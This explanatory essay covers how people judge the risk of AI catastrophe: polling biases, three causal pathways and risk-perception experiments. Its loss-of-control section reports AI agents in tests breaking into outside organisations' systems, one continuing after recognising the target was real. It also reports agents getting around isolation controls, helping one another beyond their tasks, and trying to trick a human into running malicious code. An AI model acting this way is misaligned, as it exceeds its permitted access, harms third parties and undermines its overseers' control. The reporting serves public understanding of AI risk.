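If a pollster asked people for the probability of each pathway and added up the answers, the total would probably be higher than the probability the same people give for AI catastrophe in general. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in their 1994 support theory.

According to the theory, people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Each description has some "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence and examples that it brings to mind. If A is the event as described and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

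s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Splitting a general description into named cases reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or given little weight. Support for the event then tends to grow, although the event is the same as before.

Tversky and Koehler tested this with causes of death in the United States. One group of participants estimated, on average, that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. Others estimated the shares for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and all other natural causes (33%). Those three categories cover the same deaths, but the estimates add up to 73%.

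Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%. A pollster then asks her how likely it is that a catastrophe by that date will be caused mainly by terrorists using AI to make a virus, by AI-controlled weapons starting a world war, or by an AI system escaping human control. She answers 2% for each. Since a catastrophe can have only one main cause, her answers imply a total chance of at least 6%, twice her first figure.

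In the formula, her first answer corresponds to a support of 3 for catastrophe and 97 for no catastrophe. If naming the pathways raises the support for catastrophe to 6 and leaves the other figure unchanged, her judged probability rises to 6/103, or about 5.8%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

The example depends on the words "main cause". If the pollster had asked only whether each event would lead to catastrophe by 2100, the three could overlap, because an escaped AI might also help terrorists. Three chances of 2% could then give any total from 2%, if all three always happened together, to 6%, if no two ever did. If the events were independent, the total would be 5.9%. Her original 3% would be possible only if the pathways overlapped a great deal.

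Rounding makes the problem worse. If a pollster asked about ten separate pathways, a person who wrote 1% for each, meaning "hardly any chance", could end up with a total of 10%.

The 6% may reflect her real belief as much as the 3% does. She may have forgotten about engineered viruses when she first answered, in which case the reminder improved her estimate. Or the details may have made each story seem more plausible than it is. Support theory predicts that the total will tend to rise, but not which figure is closer to the truth.

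Describing pathways can also lower people's estimates. This "unlikelihood effect" arises when researchers give people a small probability for each pathway, whereas the woman in the example had to supply her own. A newspaper that describes three vivid pathways may therefore raise its readers' estimates, but it may lower them if it adds "a one-in-a-thousand chance" to each.

The same reasoning applies to lists of causes of extinction, such as YouGov's, which has separate items for an asteroid, a solar flare and a volcano or tsunami, but only one for AI. If YouGov had split AI into "a virus designed with AI", "a war started by AI" and "AI escaping human control", more people would probably have picked at least one of them. AI's fifth place therefore depends partly on how finely YouGov divided the other dangers.

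### When one cause works through another

Most lists present causes as separate, but AI could bring about some of the others. A person who thinks terrorists will use AI to make a deadly virus could pick "a pandemic", "artificial intelligence" or both. Someone who fears that a faulty AI warning system will set off a nuclear exchange could likewise pick nuclear war, AI or both. If they pick only the pandemic or the war, the pollster records no concern about AI.

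In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours raised a related doubt about an American poll in which pandemics ranked below several other threats. It wondered whether people know that engineered pandemics seem especially dangerous compared with natural ones. People who picture a natural outbreak may rate the threat lower than they would if they pictured an engineered one.

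Elsey and Moss came closest to allowing for this, with a separate category for pandemics that respondents described as man-made, through experiments or bioterrorism. But they had no category for a pandemic or war that AI had helped cause, and few people filling in three short blanks would explain such a chain of events anyway.

Even a modest overlap would matter. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 55% picked nuclear war and 16% picked AI, so at least 39% picked nuclear war but not AI. If one in ten of those people had imagined AI helping to start the war, the share who saw AI as part of a likely route to extinction would be about 20% instead of 16%. YouGov didn't ask about AI's role in starting a war, so the one in ten is only a supposition.

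A pollster could follow up by asking people what part, if any, AI would play in each cause they picked. The answers would separate people who fear only an ordinary nuclear war from those who fear one that AI helps to start.

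## What incidents and trials show about those pathways

In 2026, criminals and state-sponsored hackers used AI in cyberattacks, and AI models from two companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. None of these incidents came close to destroying civilisation, and most of the evidence concerns how such a catastrophe might begin.

The table breaks three of the pathways into steps.

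| Step | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI helps attackers break into important computer systems | AI helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen | An AI system acts outside its limits |
| 2 | Power, water or finance fails for a long time | The disease spreads faster than health services can contain it | The system keeps working against human wishes, and people cannot stop it |
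| 3 | The failure spreads across many countries | It kills a large share of humanity | It gains the means to do harm worldwide |
| 4 | Societies fail to recover | Societies fail to recover | Societies fail to recover |

### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. It said attackers were combining cheap AI models with automated hacking tools that security professionals had built to test defences. The combination works faster and searches more thoroughly than a human attacker, and it costs little to run on a large scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

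The NCSC did not think the attacks were novel. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical hacker lacked. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools are easy to detect for now, although future versions may be stealthier.

On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been under way since at least October, against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". That description could cover a break-in at a police database as well as an attack on a power station. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The warning is therefore good evidence that the attacks are happening, but not of how much damage they do.

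The FBI's wording could also mislead the public. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI called the cyberattack campaigns "SI-enabled". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a Trump administration order directs agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence". A reader who didn't know this could easily conclude that a superintelligence was attacking the government.

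The evidence is also changing quickly. On 1 December the NCSC published a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. This suggests that future attacks may be less familiar, but it doesn't contradict the November judgement, which was about attacks that real hackers had carried out.

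There is thus strong evidence for the first step. The second step requires power, water or finance to fail for a long time. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without modern AI, and the power companies restored it within hours. A country without electricity for months would run short of clean water, food and medicine. To cause such a long outage, attackers would have to do damage that engineers could not repair, or keep breaking in faster than defenders could shut them out. No AI-assisted attack is known to have done either.

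The failure would then have to spread. Countries run their power and water systems on different equipment, which makes a single worldwide attack difficult, but they share a lot of software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. It was an accident, and most of the machines were working again within about a week.

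AI's speed and low cost could matter most at this step. Repair crews and spare parts are normally available because only a few places need them at once. Simultaneous attacks on hundreds of utilities could turn short outages into long ones, even if they used only well-known weaknesses. So the NCSC's finding that the attacks weren't novel is more reassuring about a single attack than about a very large number of them.

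Finally, societies would have to fail to recover. Germany and Japan rebuilt after the Second World War, which did far more damage than any cyberattack has. But they had help from countries that were still functioning, and after a worldwide collapse there would be no such countries.

It is also unclear who would want this outcome. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will very probably make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Criminals mostly want money, which would be worthless if the financial system collapsed, and a hostile government would usually want its own country to survive. A catastrophe would probably require an attacker with unusual aims or an attack that did much more harm than intended.

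An attack could do that by starting a war. If a nuclear-armed state mistook a computer break-in for the start of a military strike, the cyberattack would not need to disable anything for long. No AI-assisted attack has led to such a crisis, but this route skips some of the least plausible steps in the table.

### Biological weapons

Nobody is known to have caused an outbreak with a pathogen made with AI's help, so the evidence on this pathway comes from trials and companies' own tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

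The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' usual filters against dangerous requests turned off. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who judged the work did not know which group each participant was in.

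The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters predicted how many would succeed.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to complete the core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with AI, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the core tasks. The forecasters had overestimated both how many people would succeed and how much AI would help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a practical task teaches more than reading instructions.

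But the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with this success rate would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. They also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. After combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

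The trial also left out much of the work a real attacker would have to do to make a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial may also have understated the danger, because it tested only novices, and a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions.

The trial's greatest limitation is that most of its models came out before July 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into capable virologists, but it can't show what the models of late 2026 would do for beginners, let alone for experts.

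Evidence on newer models comes mainly from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one concerns new weapons. A model would reach the higher threshold if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise need. In 2026, Anthropic treated its newer models as having reached the lower threshold but judged that they had not reached the higher one. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either.

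These judgements are compatible with the trial's null result because they concern later models, and the higher threshold is about experts, whom the trial excluded. As a precaution, a company can also treat a model as past a threshold without evidence that anyone has used it to make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version open to everyone has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the other version.

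Anthropic set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. It also revised its threshold for new weapons in 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). Outsiders have checked some of this work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1 and found that the assessment depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than May 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

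Many specialists nevertheless think a biological attack could do more harm than a cyberattack, mainly because a pathogen spreads on its own. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection, with no further action by the attacker. Malicious software can copy itself too, but it damages machines, and people die only if something they depend on stops working. An engineer can also restore a computer from a backup, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

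Anthropic's risk report reflects this view, since it covers biological and chemical weapons but does not include cyberattacks among its main threats. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

The later steps of this pathway are uncertain too. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, and civilisation survived. That was about 3% of humanity, well below the tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe. A designed pathogen might be deadlier than anything in nature, but people would isolate themselves once they knew about it. Pandemics have at least spread worldwide before, whereas no cyberattack has killed people on that scale.

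### Loss of control

The first widely reported incidents of AI systems acting outside their limits came in summer 2026. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during a hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. For most of the time, they treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. A headline such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*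 is accurate, but readers may picture a machine that turned on people.

One of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, and says even the newest model went further than the company would have liked. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, and the two victims it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

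OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence for this pathway. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got around controls meant to isolate them, and that some agents went beyond their assigned tasks to help one another. It calls the incident a "warning shot". The agents were mostly looking for ways to pass a test, which is very different from wanting to overthrow humanity. But a system can harm people without hating them, and these agents did things that no human had directed.

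Government testers have seen similar behaviour. Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions in tests, including an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code.

There is therefore good evidence for the first step, but much less for the second. The agents escaped notice for a while, but the companies stopped the activity once they understood it, and neither had to overcome resistance from its own models. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to keep operating after people discovered it and tried to shut it down. It would also need aims that lasted beyond a single task, and enough power over weapons, infrastructure or people to do harm worldwide. None of the disclosed incidents involved anything like that.

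How reassuring this is depends on why the systems went no further. The gap between these incidents and a catastrophe is wide if the systems had no tendency to resist people, but it will narrow as models improve if they only lacked the ability. OpenAI's account somewhat supports the second explanation, because it describes models as now persistent and collaborative enough to break into several systems unless safeguards prevent it.

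European regulators have treated the incidents as serious. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

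Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents that happened during testing. Investigators will examine whether the companies assessed and reduced their risks properly, so even a large fine would provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

### Learning about an event that has never happened

Incidents can show how often the early steps happen. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate depends on how the company had set up its tests, so it is hard to apply elsewhere. The last step, the collapse of civilisation, has no cases to count.

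Suppose a man thinks that loss of control would lead to catastrophe by 2100 only if four things happened in turn. He puts the chance of the first at 50%. If it happens, he gives the second a 10% chance, and if that happens, he gives the third 10% as well. He gives the last a 2% chance if all the others have happened. His estimate for the whole pathway is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

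Then he reads about the summer's incidents and decides that the first step has already happened. His 50% for that step becomes 100%, which doubles his overall estimate to 1 in 5,000. Ten more incidents of the same kind would not raise it further unless they changed his mind about a later step. If they convinced him that AI systems were harder to stop than he had thought, he might raise the second figure to 20%, which would double his total again. If the companies' speed in regaining control impressed him, he might lower the second figure instead.

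The incidents don't directly help him estimate the last figure, but it matters just as much. If he had started with 20% instead of 2%, every total would have been ten times higher. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened in 2026 and still give very different estimates. This is one reason news about AI can't settle whether a lay estimate of 2% or one of 1 in 30 million is nearer the truth.

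The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT came out four years ago. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% in each year since then, the chance of getting through all four years without one would have been about 66%. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to observe one.

People who want stronger action on AI often reply that waiting for data on how often AI causes catastrophes means waiting for a catastrophe. They are right that precautions shouldn't depend on a track record, because the first catastrophe might leave no survivors to take them. But their reply isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, and people could use it to defend precautions against any disaster they could imagine.

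Engineers can partly get round this problem by estimating the chance of a rare nuclear accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which fail often enough to count. AI has no such list of well-understood parts, and a system that behaves safely in a thousand tests may behave differently when it has more power. Still, evidence about early steps towards a catastrophe can justify a change of judgement before one happens. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that the recent incidents had made it less certain.

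## Experiments on why small risks worry people and what changes their minds

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, yet one may worry about it far more than the other. Psychologists have studied reactions to small chances of great harm for decades, but mostly with nuclear power, floods, electric shocks and money, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to AI. The experiments on what changes people's minds are newer, and most concern AI.

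### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors. Participants judged how risky each hazard was, whether people could control it, how many it might kill at once and how well science understood it. In his review *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that most of these qualities clustered into two groups. "Dread risk" covers hazards that people feel they cannot control and that could kill many at once. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects.

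The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier lay people thought it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Specialists' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while specialists ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, while specialists ranked them seventh.

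Lay people may call something very risky even if they expect it to kill few people in a typical year. This would help explain how a person could see a "significant" risk that AI will destroy humanity, as 20% of Americans did in the Politico poll of September 2026, and still put the probability at 1%.

Advanced AI seems to have most of the qualities that make a hazard frightening, according to Slovic's research. It is new, experts disagree about it, and nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe. These qualities suggest that people would fear AI, but some of the evidence doesn't fit. In April 2023, 72% of American adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Familiarity should also make a hazard less alarming, but in YouGov's polling that month, the people who used AI tools most were the most concerned about extinction. Perhaps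 using chatbots doesn't make the systems people fear any more familiar.

### How much a 1% chance weighs

While dread concerns the kind of harm, a second line of research deals with its probability. It suggests that people give small chances more weight than their size warrants, even when they know exactly how small they are. This idea is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

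Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the effect with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 1% chance of losing $400, and a series of certain losses. The student's choices between them showed which certain loss felt as bad as the gamble. The expected loss, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, was $4, but the median student treated the gamble as equal to losing $14 for certain.

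From such choices Tversky and Kahneman estimated a "decision weight", the influence that a probability has on a choice. For losses, their formula is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69),

where p is the stated probability. For a 1% chance, p^0.69 is about 0.042 and (1 − p)^0.69 is about 0.993. They add up to 1.035, which becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.04, or 4%. A person with average weights would therefore treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it counted for 4%.

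The formula gives these weights for other probabilities.

| Stated chance of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

The weight is separate from a person's belief about the chance. The students knew that the chance was 1%, because the computer had told them, and would have said so if asked. This distinction makes the theory useful here, because a person can sincerely give a low estimate and still care about the risk more than the number seems to justify.

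The basic pattern is well established for choices about money. IPS News' *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes a study that asked more than 4,000 people in 19 countries the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. The study found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions.

The 4% figure is much less reliable. Tversky and Kahneman tested chances as low as 1%, but they described the formula as a reasonably good approximation only between 5% and 95%. It fits their own data loosely at the low end. People felt that a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, which is 3.5 times the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the equivalent certain loss was $3, only 1.5 times the expected loss.

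For chances of one in millions, the formula is a guess, because no one in the experiment faced a gamble with a chance remotely that small. When people answered in odds, their median estimate for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million. The formula gives that a weight of about 1 in 144,000, roughly 200 times the stated chance.

Extinction differs from these gambles in other ways too. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to be especially averse to small chances of loss only "provided the outcomes are not extreme", and extinction is the most extreme outcome possible. They also warned that people may weigh a chance differently when its size is unknown. Probability weighting is therefore a good reason to expect that people can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still worry about it, but it can't be used to predict how much they will worry.

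### When feelings drown out the number

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, took a flight about a week after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. He believed the probability of danger was very low, but he still had a miserable night beforehand. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that this is common because, when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

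Much of his case rests on an experiment from the year before. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, or to avoid losing $20. The table gives the median answers.

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| To avoid an electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Students would pay 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid a slim chance of one. For a shock, they would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certainty as to avoid a slim chance, so the mere possibility of a shock accounted for most of what they would pay.

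Rottenstreich and Hsee found something similar with prizes. Most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting their choice. The result did not hold up when Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Many Labs 2*. They found a very small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications.

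The failed replication did not include the shocks, which are the closer parallel to a catastrophe. Other researchers have since found distorted probability weights in choices about painful shocks, so the general idea still has support. But the shock experiment was small and its companion result did not replicate, so it is weak evidence of how far fear makes people ignore probabilities.

Sunstein writes that large differences in probability often matter to people, but that when emotions are strong, they matter less than standard theories predict. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues likewise argue that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered judgement of it.

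If this applies to AI, a person might worry just as much after answering "1 in 30 million" as after answering "2%". Researchers could test this by asking people how worried they are after they answer in each format. The results would help in interpreting the surveys by showing whether the huge drop in the estimates came with any change in worry.

Feelings can also affect the estimate itself. In an experiment from 2000, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, although they had heard nothing new about its benefits. Learning of greater benefits made people judge the risk lower. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two later studies that replicated the link. People seem to judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling that a technology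 is good or bad.

Rethink Priorities found that people who worried about AI also tended to expect it to do more harm than good overall. That would fit the idea that disliking AI makes people rate its risks higher. Someone who resents AI for threatening their job, for example, might for that reason alone think it likelier to kill everyone. This is only a tendency, since some people expect both great benefits and disaster. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 60% thought AI likely to help solve problems such as cancer and 53% thought it likely to destroy humanity, so at least 13% must have thought both likely.

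### Small chances treated as zero

People also ignore small risks, and there is just as much evidence for this as for the overreaction that the experiments so far suggest. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes research on people who refused flood insurance even when government subsidies brought its price far below its value. One explanation is that they judged future floods by those they remembered. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason, since nobody has lived through one. He has long campaigned about the danger from AI, but the flood insurance studies he summarises were done by other people and are independent of that cause.

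Some people can ignore a small risk while others in the same group give it too much weight. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey let people bid for insurance against an unlikely loss. Some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, so the average bid would have represented almost none of them.

Answers about AI are split in a similar way. In Rethink Priorities' poll of June 2023, many American adults put the chance of extinction at zero or about 1%, while others gave very high figures. This similarity doesn't prove a common cause, because the people bidding for insurance knew the probability and disagreed about what to do, while the poll's respondents disagreed about the probability. Still, the split in both cases is a reason not to look for one explanation of how "the public" reacts to a small risk.

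### The number of victims

Concern also grows much more slowly than the size of a disaster. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups heard that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year. The groups said they would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

People will pay more to prevent more human deaths, but not in proportion to the number. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, researchers multiplied the stated number of deaths by 600, and the amount people would pay to remove the danger only quadrupled. Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people respond to a single image, such as an exhausted bird soaked in oil, which stays the same however many birds there are.

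Extinction might be an exception, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people see it that way, in studies with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

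People agreed that extinction was the worst outcome and that humanity should prevent it. But in the plain version of the question, fewer than a quarter thought that the difference between a recoverable disaster and extinction was greater than the difference between no disaster and a recoverable one. Most didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad. We would expect this from people who count deaths, since the recoverable disaster kills four times as many people as the further step to extinction.

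More people judged extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and his colleagues changed the scenario. The share was close to half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and when the victims were zebras. It also rose when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and reached about three quarters when survival would have led to an extremely good future. The researchers conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, which distracts them from thinking about the future.

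These studies measured how bad people think extinction would be, not how likely they think it is, and they were not about AI. But they suggest that survey questions about "extinction" and "catastrophe" may provoke similar feelings, although the two outcomes can differ by billions of deaths. They also suggest that a warning about AI will affect people differently if it emphasises the loss of humanity's future.

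### When people exaggerate and when they shrug

The best-known practical account of when people overreact to small risks and when they ignore them comes from Peter Sandman, an American consultant who has advised companies, governments and campaigners on how to talk about risk for more than 40 years. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) argues that people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and very unlikely. In Sandman's view, people focus on one and play down the other because a terrible outcome calls for precautions, while an unlikely one calls for getting on with life.

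He thinks their choice depends on "outrage", his word for how upsetting a risk is, which includes fear as well as anger. He compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people across the country each year with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within the next decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but the public will probably tolerate the first and certainly not the second.

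By this reasoning, extinction should alarm people more than almost anything, but Sandman thinks it often doesn't, for several reasons. Some people find it too frightening to think about and deny it. Others believe that nothing they do could help, or that preventing it is somebody else's job. Drivers can put on a seat belt, but few people could name anything they could do against an AI takeover, one of his examples. Many also picture anyone who predicts the end of the world as a man with a scraggly beard and a hand-drawn sign.

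He adds that people may dislike the precautions more than the danger. Someone who looks forward to what AI could do has a motive to decide it is safe, just as someone attached to their car has a motive to doubt climate change. This fits the experiments in which learning about a technology's benefits made people judge it less risky.

Sandman also describes a "seesaw", in which people who are torn about a risk tend to stress whichever side the speaker leaves out. If they are told how horrific a catastrophe would be, they reply that it will never happen, and if they are told how unlikely it is, they reply that it would be horrific. If he is right, a campaigner who talks only about the horror of extinction may leave undecided listeners less worried than before.

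This account is based on a practitioner's long experience, not an experiment, and it can explain opposite reactions to AI, since alarm can be put down to outrage and calm to denial. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure outrage separately and predict the public's reaction in advance. The seesaw is easier to test. Researchers could give undecided people the same facts about AI, stress the horror to some and the low probability to others, and compare how worried the two groups are afterwards.

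### Whether the public and the experts agree about AI

The public feared nuclear power, though specialists thought it fairly safe. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023), David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, concludes that experts and the public, by contrast, both see AI as the greatest risk to humanity.

His evidence about specialists comes mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear technology at 0.55%. The superforecasters gave lower figures (0.38% and 0.074%), but they also thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear technology.

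Mandel also cites Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. In July 2023 its forecasters estimated that if a global catastrophe happened, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause, compared with 33% for nuclear war. The AI figure had mostly been between 20% and 30% until September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, while the nuclear war figure had changed much less.

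The evidence about the public is thinner. In the tournament's survey of college graduates, the median estimate for extinction from AI was close to the experts', but that doesn't show that the graduates thought AI the greatest danger. When polls in spring 2023 asked Americans to compare causes of extinction, respondents put nuclear weapons far ahead of AI. People who forecast on Metaculus in their spare time can't represent the public either.

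The superforecasters ranked AI first among extinction risks, but thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was more likely than an AI catastrophe.

Mandel cautions that agreement between the two groups wouldn't show whether they were both right or both overestimating the danger. He points out that no past event resembles the arrival of a machine more intelligent than people, so both sides argue from loose analogies. This helps explain why estimates differ so widely, and it leaves open how easily an argument can shift them.

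### An hour of argument at Harvard

The most direct evidence of lay people changing their estimates of AI risk comes from the Harvard talk of 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised questions and objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Audience members filled in the same questionnaire before and after.

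About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both questionnaires for 89 of them. The median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same band both times. Of the 35 who changed band, 29 chose a higher one.

The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing.

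| Previous knowledge | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole.

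Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to judge the objections, such as the claim that chatbots might understand human values because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but there were only ten experts, and two of them account for the whole decline. Another explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments, which therefore gave them no new reason to change their estimates.

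The event is weak evidence of how the wider public would react. The audience had chosen to come, and began with estimates far above those in any national survey. The study had no control group, such as people who answered twice but heard a talk on another subject, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. Listeners may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Soares, the advocate whose persuasiveness the study measured, was also one of its two authors.

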